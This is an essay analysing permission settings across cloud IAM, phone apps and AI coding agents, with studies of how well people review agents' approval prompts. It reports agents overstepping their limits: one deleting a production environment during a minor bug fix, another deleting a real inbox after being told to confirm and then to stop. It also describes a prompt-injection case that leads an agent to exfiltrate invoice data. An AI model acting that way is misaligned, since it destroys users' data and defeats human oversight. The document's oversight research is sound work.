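Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations*, give a less flattering account of how settings come about. They surveyed 221 current and former operators, mostly in Europe, about misconfigurations they had come across and what had contributed to them. Lack of knowledge came up for 79% of operators, one person having sole responsibility for 77%, and insufficient quality assurance for 73%. Among causes to do with the systems themselves, the most common was the use of defaults. (These are shares of operators who had met each cause at least once, so they don't show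 how many misconfigurations each one was behind.)

One operator whom Dietrich and colleagues interviewed said that with a new system, "getting it working is usually more important" than learning what all the switches do. The operator may have rationally decided to save effort, but the remark sounds more like that of someone who never considered the question. A middle level can be a good choice under the cost model even if nobody deliberately picked it, so a sensible setting doesn't show that anyone deliberated carefully.

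Assessment also costs more when the operator lacks knowledge. If an inexperienced operator needs an hour per case instead of 20 minutes, the 72 cases cost about $6,100, and the software firm needs roughly three years to recover that amount compared with using its middle level. The operator's answers will probably be less accurate too, and if no one else is responsible for the system, the mistakes may go unnoticed.

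May, Biermann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 41 security practitioners for *Asking Security Practitioners*, all in Europe and many from the researchers' own networks. The practitioners rated dependencies between pieces of software, outdated software and inconsistent configurations as the most relevant causes of vulnerable configurations. All three can arise after someone has set a system up correctly, so they are failures of upkeep at least as much as of the first assessment. A company that budgets $2,000 for the assessment and nothing for maintenance is likely to run into them.

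In the same survey, 68% of practitioners named accepting the risk as a typical response to a vulnerable configuration. That can be a good decision, like the software firm's decision to allow reads. But 90% said they usually learned of such problems through security incidents, while 76% named routine software testing (they could give several answers). If a company accepts a risk only after an incident reveals it, the company didn't weigh that risk beforehand.

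Dietrich and colleagues similarly found that 77% of their operators said they had misconfigured a system, but only 31% knew of a case where this had led to a security incident. So nobody learned from most of these mistakes how much harm they could do. When an incident did happen, 53% said it improved their organization's security more than discovering a harmless mistake did, although some added that such improvements didn't last.

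### When one person pays and another is harmed

In the software firm example so far, the same party bears both the lost time and the harm from accidents. In practice, the developer who uses the agent loses time to its permission prompts, while the company or its customers bear most of the harm from an accident.

Suppose the developer bears the whole cost of being asked but only 5% of any harm, perhaps through a lost bonus or an unpleasant meeting. The developer's share of the expected harm from production changes is $45 a week, while approving them costs the developer $50. The developer is therefore better off allowing everything, even though this costs the company $1,095 a week. A security officer who takes the blame for accidents and never sees a prompt has the opposite incentive, and would require approval for every action.

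The person who does the assessment may gain little from it. An engineer who spends 24 hours on the 72 cases falls three days behind on other work, while most of the benefit goes to colleagues, who see fewer prompts, and to the company, which has fewer accidents. Unless a manager counts those three days as part of the job, the engineer is personally better off keeping the middle level, even in the case where the benefits of assessment make up for the effort within two weeks.

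Company budgets may make this worse. When Dietrich and colleagues asked 221 operators whether their company budgets for mistakes such as misconfigurations and security incidents, 112 disagreed, 26 agreed, and the rest were neutral or gave no rating. In a company that doesn't budget for mistakes, the $2,000 counts against somebody's budget this month, but the expected harm isn't counted until an incident happens.

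Harm to outsiders is the most difficult case, because the whole company can be in the developer's position. Herley noted that American banks absorbed nearly all the losses from online fraud, so customers had little reason to put effort into preventing it. With agents, the company often makes the decision and its customers may suffer the loss. If confidential messages cause $1,500 of expected harm a week and customers bear more than 96% of it, the company's share is less than the $60 it would spend on checking them. Letting the agent send those messages unchecked is then cheaper for the company, and assessing its own costs more carefully would not change that.

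## What do cloud accounts and phone apps show about teams that could grant less?

Long before anyone deployed AI agents, companies set permissions for cloud software and developers requested them for phone apps. In both cases, a team could have listed exactly what its program needed. We'd expect broad access that nobody revises if making that list takes more effort than teams will put in, and access between broad and minimal if people are drawn to middle options.

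### How cloud permissions work

A company that rents computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google controls access to it through identity and access management, or IAM. An identity is an account for a person or program. A policy is a list of rules about what identities may do. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, divide each rule into four parts: the identity, the action, the resource (such as a file or database) and whether to allow or deny the action. A role is a named set of permissions that a company can give to many identities.

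Amazon names each permission after a service and an action. An asterisk is a wildcard, which matches anything. For Amazon's S3 storage service, the choices look like this:

| Permission | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `s3:GetObject` | Reading a stored file |
| `s3:Get*` | Every S3 action whose name starts with "Get" |
| `s3:*` | Every S3 action, including deleting files |
| `*` | Every action in every Amazon service |

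Wildcards work for resources too. A rule that allows `s3:GetObject` on the resource `*` lets a program read the files in every bucket in the account. Yeboah-Duako and Datta blame this pattern for the exposure of more than 700 buckets in a breach at the bank Capital One.

Cloud providers also publish ready-made policies for common jobs, which save work but often allow more than a particular program needs. The provider can also change these policies. In December 2021, Amazon accidentally let the role used by its support staff read customers' stored files, when it had meant to allow access only to information about the files.

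These rules allow or deny an action, normally without waiting for a person to approve it. Cloud accounts therefore provide evidence about the scope of permissions, but little about approval rules.

### From a refused request to a permanent role

Suppose a developer at the retailer from the earlier examples writes a program that saves a summary of the day's orders every night. The first run fails with "access denied". The developer adds permission to save files in one bucket, but the program fails again because the retailer encrypts its files, and saving an encrypted file requires a permission from a second service. After a third failure, the developer allows every action in both services on every resource. The program now works, but it has more than a hundred permissions when it needs only two.

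Nothing prompts anyone to look at the role again. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) points out that users tell administrators when the system refuses a request but rarely notice or complain about having too much access. The next developer may copy the role, and Sonrai Security's *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used* lists such copying as a common cause of excess permissions. If the retailer later drops the nightly summary, the role will probably stay.

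Administrators often fix refused requests by weakening security. In *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, Shen, Shan and Zhou cite an earlier study in which 38.1% of real cases ended with a fix that introduced a security weakness. They also describe a forum question about a refused request on a web server, where the answer with the most votes was to turn off access control completely. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017) attributes many of these weaknesses to trial and error, which it traces to error messages that don't explain enough. Shen, Shan and Zhou also identify uninformative logs as one of the main reasons.

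Shen and colleagues tested whether better information helps by giving 11 professionals and 9 graduate students five problems based on real refusals. For each problem, half the participants got a report that listed the settings responsible, several possible fixes and what else each fix would allow. A security expert judged 44% of the fixes made without the report insecure, compared with 2% of those made with it. Participants also took 62% less time with the report.

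In one problem, a student volunteer couldn't open this year's university applications. Four of the ten participants without the report added the volunteer to the admissions officers' group, which could also read financial records. But in the easiest problem, nobody made an insecure change, with or without the report.

This is the best evidence here that effort keeps people from granting less access, because they chose narrow access when it became easy to find. It isn't conclusive, since the report also warned people about the consequences of each fix, and for some of them the warning may have mattered more than the time saved.

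### How much access goes unused

Several companies have compared the permissions that identities hold with the ones they use. The main sources are three Microsoft reports, the *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, the *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* and the *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report*, and the *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, which Oso produced with the data security company Cyera.

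| Source | Sample | Finding | What the publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | Risk assessments at over 150 organizations | More than 90% of identities used under 5% of their permissions | A tool for managing cloud permissions |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Over 500 risk assessments | Identities used 1% of their permissions; over half could reach everything | The same tool, renamed |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 209 million identities in customers' clouds during 2023 | Identities used 2% of their permissions; over half could reach everything | The same tool |
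| Oso, 2026 | 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions in business applications | Workers used 4% of permissions in 90 days | Permission controls, including for agents |

Oso says its work is the first it knows of on how people use permissions in production, but Microsoft had been publishing similar measurements for cloud infrastructure since 2021. The rise from 1% to 2% probably isn't a meaningful improvement, because the customers in the sample may have changed.

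The headline percentages could be this low even if many accounts had exactly the access they need, so they don't show that nearly every account has about fifty or a hundred times the access it needs. In a hypothetical company with 100 identities, fifty hold all 40,000 permissions that the cloud providers offer and use 400 each. The other fifty hold 20 permissions each and use every one. Together they use 21,000 of 2,001,000 permissions, or about 1%. Averaging each identity's percentage instead would give about 50%.

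The catalogue of permissions also grows. Microsoft counted about 40,000 in 2022 and 51,000 in 2023. An administrator with access to everything who uses 400 permissions would go from 1% to 0.8% over that year without anybody making a decision. (The administrator's access did get broader, because a full wildcard covers new actions as soon as the provider adds them.)

Idle accounts also lower the figures. In Microsoft's 2023 report, over 60% of identities hadn't used any permission in 90 days. Such an account scores 0% whether it holds two permissions or 40,000. Oso's results have the same problem. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days. Workers who did something used 17% of their permissions. If the 17% and the overall 4% are both averages over permissions, then about 76% of all permissions belonged to people who did nothing, and about 20% were the unused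 permissions of active people. Most of the waste would then come from accounts that nobody closed or reduced, and less from active workers with overly broad roles.

Somebody may also need an unused permission later. If an accountant uses a permission once a year, on a fixed date, about 75% of possible 90-day windows will miss it. A permission to restore a database from a backup might go unused for years, but a company should still have somebody who holds it. Rare use could explain a fair number of idle permissions, but it can't plausibly explain why over half of identities could reach everything, since a company doesn't need most of its accounts to be able to do every job in an emergency.

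That last finding is also the most useful for the question about middle levels, because it doesn't depend on the size of the catalogue and it concerns access to everything, which is an extreme setting. The organizations may not be typical, because Microsoft drew them from its own risk assessments and customers, but they had many narrower options.

More recent figures support the same conclusion but have similar weaknesses. NHI Mgmt Group's *Unused cloud permissions are widening enterprise blast radius* applies Sonrai Security's 92% figure only to sensitive permissions, though the figure sounds like a count of all cloud permissions. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* reports that 65% of organizations have "forgotten" credentials, meaning unused or unchanged keys tied to high-risk identities. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* reports that the share of Amazon cloud users with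 access keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. Sonrai, Tenable and Datadog all sell security products. Datadog's figure is the most direct evidence that teams leave access alone, because it measures the age of keys and doesn't require judging what access anyone needs.

In a 2025 survey, 31% of organizations that had a cloud breach named excessive permissions as a cause, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity Security*. That figure doesn't measure how often excessive permissions lead to a breach, which a team would need to know to decide whether trimming them is worthwhile.

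### Comparing permissions with code

Yeboah-Duako and Datta avoided the problem of rare use by reading programs' code to work out which permissions they could need. They analysed 789 applications from public code repositories, all built on Amazon's service for running small pieces of code, and found that 47.7% had more permissions than their code required. The median application had nine permissions and needed one.

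The averages are much more striking but less informative, because wildcards account for nearly all of the excess permissions. In the paper's results, the average application had 683 permissions and needed 2.4, although the introduction gives 419 and 1.55. The 184 applications that used wildcards for actions averaged 2,878 permissions each, while the other 605 averaged about 15, so 23% of the applications held about 98% of the permissions.

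This study also has one of the few direct measurements of how often teams apply a single rule to everything. In 88.6% of the applications, one policy covered all the functions, and 6.6% had a separate policy for each function. But there were only 1,293 functions in total, so at least 285 applications must have had just one function, and for those a shared policy is the same as a separate one. Some of the repositories may also be demonstrations that never handled a company's real data.

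One of the applications manages a list of tasks. It has five functions, and each needs only one permission, such as reading the list or deleting a task, on the same database table. The developers gave all five functions the same six permissions, so the function that displays the list can also delete tasks.

This example suggests why a single permission level for unlike jobs tends to be broad. A function breaks if the shared policy leaves out something it needs, so the policy has to cover the most demanding function, and the others get the same access. An approval rule creates less pressure to be permissive, because an agent that has to ask can still finish its work once somebody answers. That may be why teams report moderate approval rules for agents with very broad scope.

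Trimming a policy can also break things. When Yeboah-Duako and Datta ran some of the applications with reduced permissions, one function stopped working because their tool had missed a call that went through another company's code. A developer who expects this has a good reason to leave a working policy alone. Any breakage would be immediate and traceable to the developer, while the benefit would be preventing a breach that might never have happened.

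### Ready-made roles in the middle

Microsoft's and Google's clouds offer ready-made roles at roughly three levels. One role can only view resources, Owner has full control, and Contributor (Microsoft) or Editor (Google) falls between them. If people are drawn to the middle option, that should show in how often they assign Contributor and Editor.

The Contributor role is common. In Microsoft's 2023 report, over 85% of companies had at least one identity with excessive Contributor access, but we can't tell from this how many accounts had the role or what the alternatives were. For Google's cloud, Microsoft combined Editor with Owner, so we can't separate the middle role from the most permissive one.

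As with agents' permission levels, the middle position doesn't mean moderate harm. Microsoft warns that a Contributor can delete resources a business depends on.

Business applications have a similar problem. In the Salesforce systems it examined, Oso found that companies managed more than 80% of access through profiles, which bundle many permissions together, although Salesforce recommends smaller sets. Administrators made up around 5% of users at many organizations and nearly 30% at some. Giving a new salesperson an existing "sales" profile is much faster than working out which permissions that person needs.

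### What app developers asked for

Phone apps are a useful comparison because developers had to name each permission they wanted. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) reports that about a third of 940 Android apps requested permissions their code didn't use. The excess was small. Of the apps with this problem that the researchers' tool could fully analyse, 56% had only one unnecessary permission and 94% had four or fewer.

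Felt and colleagues concluded that most developers tried to follow least privilege but made mistakes. Android's documentation listed permission requirements for 78 methods (the commands through which an app uses the phone), while their tests found requirements for 1,259. Developers requested permissions whose names sounded relevant, copied incorrect advice from message boards, and forgot to remove permissions they had added for testing. Of the apps that unnecessarily requested camera permission, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which required no permission.

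Some developers may have deliberately requested more permissions than their apps needed. At the time, an app couldn't update automatically if the new version required more permissions, so it made sense to request them early. A developer who grants an agent enough access for its next three tasks is doing something similar.

A decade later, Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid (2023) interviewed 19 app developers for *Stuck in the Permissions With You*. The developers mostly added permissions because a feature or a library (ready-made code from someone else) needed them. Some reused code from earlier projects, and some requested two similar permissions because they weren't sure which one would prevent a crash. They rarely removed any. Nineteen interviews are too few to establish how common each habit is, but the habits closely match the errors that Felt and colleagues found in code.

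Tahaei and colleagues also mention a warning in Google's app store that tells developers when similar apps request fewer permissions. The warning reduced the number of permissions developers requested, so developers didn't want at least some of the excess, and a simple hint was enough to remove it.

Cloud developers make many of the same mistakes as phone app developers, but the excess can be hundreds of times larger. I think the most likely reason is that cloud tools make it easier to grant too much. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions and no wildcard, so developers had to add a line for each extra permission, and users saw the requests before they installed the app. In Amazon's cloud, `s3:*` grants every S3 action and is shorter than a list of the ones the application needs, and customers never see it. Cloud applications without action wildcards have about 15 permissions each, which makes them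 much more like the phone apps.

### How far the comparison goes

These cases fit an explanation based on saving effort better than one based on a preference for middle options. Teams granted broad access when it was the quickest way to get something working, granted less when the narrow choice was easy, and seldom revisited the choice. Presets probably contributed too, since using a ready-made role or copying a template saves teams from making a decision.

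These studies don't rule out a compromise effect in approval rules for agents. Someone fixing a refused request usually isn't choosing from a menu of three levels, and none of the studies varied the options to see whether the choice changed. A developer who gives a program `s3:*` to stop an error might still choose the middle setting when a coding agent shows a list of modes.

Lack of knowledge probably plays a part here too. Most of the operators in Dietrich and colleagues' survey had seen it contribute to misconfigurations. The Internet Society describes a study of community posts about cloud configuration in which authentication and access control was the most common difficulty.

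### When an agent holds the permissions

Oso argues that people don't use most of their access because they work slowly, use judgement and worry about their jobs, while an agent will try whatever it can reach. It compares a human team that, over 90 days, touches 9% of the sensitive records it can reach with an agent that could reach all of them in seconds. The 9% is measured, but Oso labels the agent's half of the comparison as illustrative.

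Microsoft found that programs used 3% of their permissions in 2023, hardly more than people did. An ordinary program leaves the rest unused because its code calls for only certain actions. An agent chooses its actions while it works, so nobody can tell from its code which permissions it will need. In the tests described earlier, some agents also picked a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do.

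An agent that is as careful as a person can still make the same permission much more dangerous because it takes more actions. Suppose an order clerk at the retailer has an account that can delete the order database, and losing the database would cost $50,000. The clerk takes 200 actions a week, and one in a million deletes the database by mistake, so the expected loss is $10 a week. An agent that uses the same account and makes mistakes at the same rate, but takes 20,000 actions a week, has an expected weekly loss of $1,000.

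If removing the permission takes an engineer two hours and costs $170, the work pays for itself in 17 weeks for the clerk and in just over a day for the agent. Even if the retailer had good reason to ignore the problem for years, continuing to do so could be a mistake. Requiring the agent to ask before deleting anything would also reduce the loss, provided the person who answers is attentive.

Something like this may have happened at Amazon in December 2025. SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* reports that the company's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a minor bug and instead deleted and recreated a production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent used access it already had.

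Outsiders can exploit idle access too. An attacker usually had to steal a password or find a software flaw to misuse an ordinary account, but with an agent it may be enough to hide instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, a method called prompt injection. A clerk who was emailed an order to export the customer list would probably ask someone about it first, whereas an agent might not.

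It is unclear how many agents inherit a person's access. Oso says most companies let this happen by default, but only 23% of organizations in Baron's survey said that agents used the permissions of the person making the request. Either way, if a team has given its cloud programs broad roles for years without an accident, that record is weak evidence that an agent would be safe with similar roles, because those programs never tried most of what their roles allowed.

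## What happens when a person must decide each request?

A company that doesn't trust an agent with broad access can require a person to approve every action. A company that settles for a middle permission level gives up that check, and how much safety it loses depends on whether people reject the bad requests. There is much more evidence on this from phones than from agents, because people have been answering permission requests on phones for well over a decade.

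### One list before installation

Early Android phones showed a permission screen once, before installing an app. It listed every permission the app requested, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) describes a study in which researchers watched 24 people install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop, without telling them that the study was about security. Four looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten had never noticed it. In a separate survey of 308 users, 17.5% said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

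Few people understood what they were accepting. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered three multiple-choice questions about what permissions allowed. For example, the permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". About 32% of respondents thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card, while 35% knew it let the app make calls.

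Some participants showed signs of approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many permission requests. Three of the ten who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to read it. Another participant had stopped worrying about the location permission because so many apps asked for it. But fatigue can't explain why ten others had never noticed the list, since they had never paid attention to it in the first place.

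The list did help some people. A fifth of the participants could describe in detail a time when an app's permissions had made them cancel an installation.

### Asking while the app is in use

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified phones that recorded every request for protected data. After a week, they showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app made a request. Participants would have refused 35% of the 423 requests they were shown, and 30 of the 36 would have refused at least one. For about half of the requests they would have refused, they thought the app didn't need the data for what it was doing; one person, for example, couldn't see why an alarm clock needed to know their location.

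Users can't settle permissions once from a list at installation, because the same permission can be reasonable at one moment and strange at another. But asking them every time was impossible, because apps obtained sensitive data, mostly locations, about 5,100 times a day on each phone, or once every 17 seconds. Three quarters of the recorded requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running.

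Phone makers settled on asking the user the first time an app requests a particular kind of data, then remembering the answer. iPhones already did this, and Android adopted it in version 6.0. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera et al., 2017) found that the remembered answer went against the user's wishes about one time in seven, because people decided differently in different situations. Apps made so many requests that this added up to thousands of errors per person every day.

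Claude Code's "don't ask again" button works in much the same way, but a saved answer, such as an allow rule for Python, can cover far more than one kind of data.

Prompts during use did get people to think about the request. In 2017, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues published *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, in which 157 people over six weeks explained their decisions just after making them. They granted 84% of requests, and refusal rates ranged from 10% for the calendar to 23% for the microphone. A main reason for either choice was whether they thought the app should need the permission. People also often refused because they knew they could change the answer later, which the old all-or-nothing list didn't allow.

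However, participants seemed reluctant about 10% of the permissions they granted. At the end of the study, the researchers asked participants about particular data that apps on their phones could already access, and they were not at all comfortable with the apps having access to 29% of it.

Participants in the 2017 study by Wijesekera's group refused far more requests, 60% on average. One likely reason is that an ordinary first prompt often appears just as somebody opens a feature that needs the data, while most requests come later and out of sight. If so, the 84% figure partly reflects when phones display the prompt.

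The largest of these studies, *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021), recorded about 36,000 decisions on app permissions by 1,719 people in ten countries. Users were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they hadn't expected. When an app included a reason for requesting a permission, the refusal rate fell from 15.4% to 7.1%.

Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean better decisions. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which a significant share of the explanations gave the wrong purpose, and a false explanation may be as persuasive as a true one. The drop may also be partly an artefact, because some apps first show their own window explaining the request. If the user says no there, Android's prompt never appears and the refusal isn't counted.

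Asking for permission during use instead of at installation therefore let people compare the request with what they were doing, and the three-choice location prompts later let them limit access to that task. But *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?*, which drew on the settings of 4,636 Android users as well as interviews and surveys, found that several common misunderstandings about what permissions meant remained under the newer prompts.

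### What a 97% approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August they approved 97%, but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Anthropic took this as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

People may well approve requests without checking them, but a high approval rate alone doesn't prove it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous and 20 are harmless but not what the user wanted. A perfectly attentive person refuses those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but lets through nearly all of the dangerous ones. To tell these two people apart, we'd have to know which requests they refused.

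In Cao and colleagues' phone study, about 29% of the participants who said they cared about privacy still refused few requests. They tended to be better at predicting what apps would ask for, so some of them probably approved many requests because they knew what they were approving.

The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become more careless, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. Auto mode also became available to many more users between the two reports, so different people may have been answering the prompts.

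The rejected plans show that users read some of what they are asked to approve. But a plan describes a whole task in ordinary language, and a user may reject it because they'd prefer a different approach, which is a different judgement from whether a command is safe. Even very attentive users would produce the gap between 39% and 3% if agents often misunderstood what people wanted but rarely proposed anything dangerous.

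*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, so people were somewhat more careful where the risk was more obvious. Wu and colleagues point out that a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action.

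Wu and colleagues also found that, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). The difference remained after adjusting for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people read prompts.

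### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic tested attention more directly by planting a bad request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the command did nothing.

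Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, so it was possible to recognize them.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, and is the best evidence of it among people who approve agents' requests. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

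Fatigue within the session also explains little of the result. If all the testers had done as well as the early ones, about 179 would have refused instead of 143, which is only 36 fewer approvals out of 910. The other approvals, about 874, must have had a cause that was present before anyone had much time to get tired. Those testers may have brought a habit of clicking from their ordinary work, not understood the command, or not cared what happened in a test environment.

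The last possibility is the main weakness of the experiment. The testers weren't working on their own code and had no files or customers to lose. A developer would presumably look harder at a command that would delete their employer's database. But the testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

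Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, the experiment also can't explain the 13.6% catch rate. It could mean that about one tester in seven is careful and would catch nearly every dangerous command, or that every tester catches about one in seven. In the first case, a company could find its careful people and send them the important requests. In the second, it would need several people to check each request, and they would have to make their mistakes independently. Giving each tester two or three dangerous commands would have helped to distinguish these cases.

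### When people expect bad requests

In other experiments, people stopped more of the requests they should have, but still not most of them. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the safe ones.

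Some of the unsafe requests would have fooled an attentive person. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an outside auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the file name is ordinary, and nothing in the prompt reveals what the file contains.

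Participants who also saw the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's earlier steps approved fewer of the unsafe requests (32.5%), but they took a median of 39 seconds per decision instead of 16 and found the work more demanding. Those given a version that connected the relevant steps for them approved 24.2% and took 33 seconds, though the difference in unsafe approvals between this version and the log could be due to chance. More information can therefore help people catch some of the unsafe requests they would miss with a plain prompt, but they take about twice as long to decide.

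*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in that file run. People mostly report accidents, so these counts don't show how often such approvals go wrong.

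In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people without a software background had to approve or refuse each of an agent's 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants blocked 59.6% of those. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Their decisions depended on the action, since 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling.

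A second group of 44 people in that experiment saw ten prompts instead of 18, because a model had already allowed eight of the actions that the task required. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that saw all 18. That is some evidence that cutting routine prompts is not enough to restore attention, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anybody.

| Experiment | Who decided | Bad requests per person | Share stopped |
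|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1, in an ordinary coding session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, every action | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The three studies used different requests and different people, so we can't attribute the gaps between their results to any one cause. But in the two smaller experiments, judging requests was the participants' whole task, and a large share of the requests were bad. A developer at work is trying to get something else done and may not see a dangerous request for weeks. Anthropic's experiment is closer to that situation, so I expect real catch rates to be nearer to its result for routine prompts, and higher when people know that a particular request is important.

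### Watching instead of approving

High approval rates would matter less if people supervised agents in another way. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argues that experienced Claude Code users supervise by watching the agent and stepping in, since they interrupt it in about 9% of turns, versus 5% for new users.

A good argument for watching the agent as it works is that a person can see where a series of actions is heading, which a single prompt doesn't show. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they worked this way, watching the agent's output and stepping in when needed.

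But most interruptions don't seem to be about safety. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. Most often, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users also stopped the agent because they had enough help to continue alone (7%) or wanted to do the next step themselves (7%). If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as other users, they step in to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

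Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern. When asked why they intervened, 65% of developers chose that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% chose that it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The 34% isn't negligible, but it doesn't measure how many risky commands went unnoticed.

Anthropic notes that the rise from 5% to 9% could also reflect experienced users taking on harder tasks, which need more human input. The Decoder was less enthusiastic about the same figures, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may interrupt less because the agent makes fewer mistakes, so changes in the intervention rate don't reliably measure attention.

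Developers who give agents more freedom also don't seem to compensate with closer review or more safeguards. In 48 of 77 comparisons between kinds of work and types of action, Wu and colleagues found that more autonomy went with more approvals without close review. They found no link between autonomy and the use of safeguards such as restricted access. The rival explanation would predict that people who watch the agent pay less attention to prompts, but Wu and colleagues didn't test this and left it as a hypothesis for later studies.

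The autonomy developers gave AI also depended more on the developer than on the type of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while average differences between activities such as testing and security accounted for only 2.1%. This fits the claim that people have one level and apply it to most tasks, but it isn't strong evidence, because about 70% of the variation came from neither source, and some of that may be individual developers adjusting the level to the task.

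Watching an agent works best when its mistakes do damage slowly and somebody can undo them. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest ran for more than 45 minutes in early 2026, and few people will watch a screen that long. The agent also has to stop when told. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and kept going after being told to stop.

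The agent can also take over some of this work by stopping to ask. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and 11% of its pauses were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Users probably pay more attention to a question the agent asks when it is unsure than to the fiftieth routine prompt. But the agent has to recognize that it is unsure, and one that mistakes the live database for a test copy has no reason to ask.

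### What weak checking does to the cost of asking

The software firm's earlier figures assumed that a person who gets a prompt stops every mistake. If reviewers stop a share c of the harm, the weekly cost of asking about an action is

A + (1 − c) × H,

where A and H are, as before, the cost of asking and the expected harm without it. Asking is worthwhile only if c is greater than A ÷ H.

For production changes, A is $50 and H is $900. If reviewers stop 13.6% of the harm, asking costs $50 + 0.864 × $900 = $828 a week, compared with $900 for letting the agent make the changes freely. Asking therefore saves the firm $72 a week, not the $850 it assumed. If reviewers stopped only 5% of the harm, the rate testers showed after 50 prompts, asking would cost $905 a week, slightly more than not asking.

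The next table recalculates all four of the firm's options. The 45% column uses the result for Hossain and colleagues' ordinary prompt.

| Permission level | Reviewers stop 100% | Reviewers stop 45% | Reviewers stop 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | $1,095 | $1,095 | $1,095 |
| Ask about everything | $610 | $1,212 | $1,556 |
| Middle level: ask only about production changes | $245 | $740 | $1,023 |
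| Ask about production changes and outside messages | $155 | $733 | $1,062 |

Asking about everything is hurt most. It beats allowing everything only if reviewers stop more than 56% of the harm (610 ÷ 1,095). Participants who had to decide on every action in the simulated day stopped slightly more than that, but they had 18 prompts and nothing else to do. The firm's staff would have to stay above 56% while reviewing requests for more than seven hours a week.

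In the last column, the middle level becomes the cheapest of the four, although it cost $90 a week more than the best setting under perfect checking. Asking a person to approve messages is no longer worthwhile, because reviewers would have to stop 40% of the harm to justify the time. A firm that paid $2,000 to assess every action would find nothing to change.

Weak checking therefore gives teams a fairly good reason to reject the strictest level, even if they have no preference for middle options. But it doesn't make the middle level safe. That level costs the firm $1,023 a week, which is about four times what the firm expected and only 7% less than having no prompts at all.

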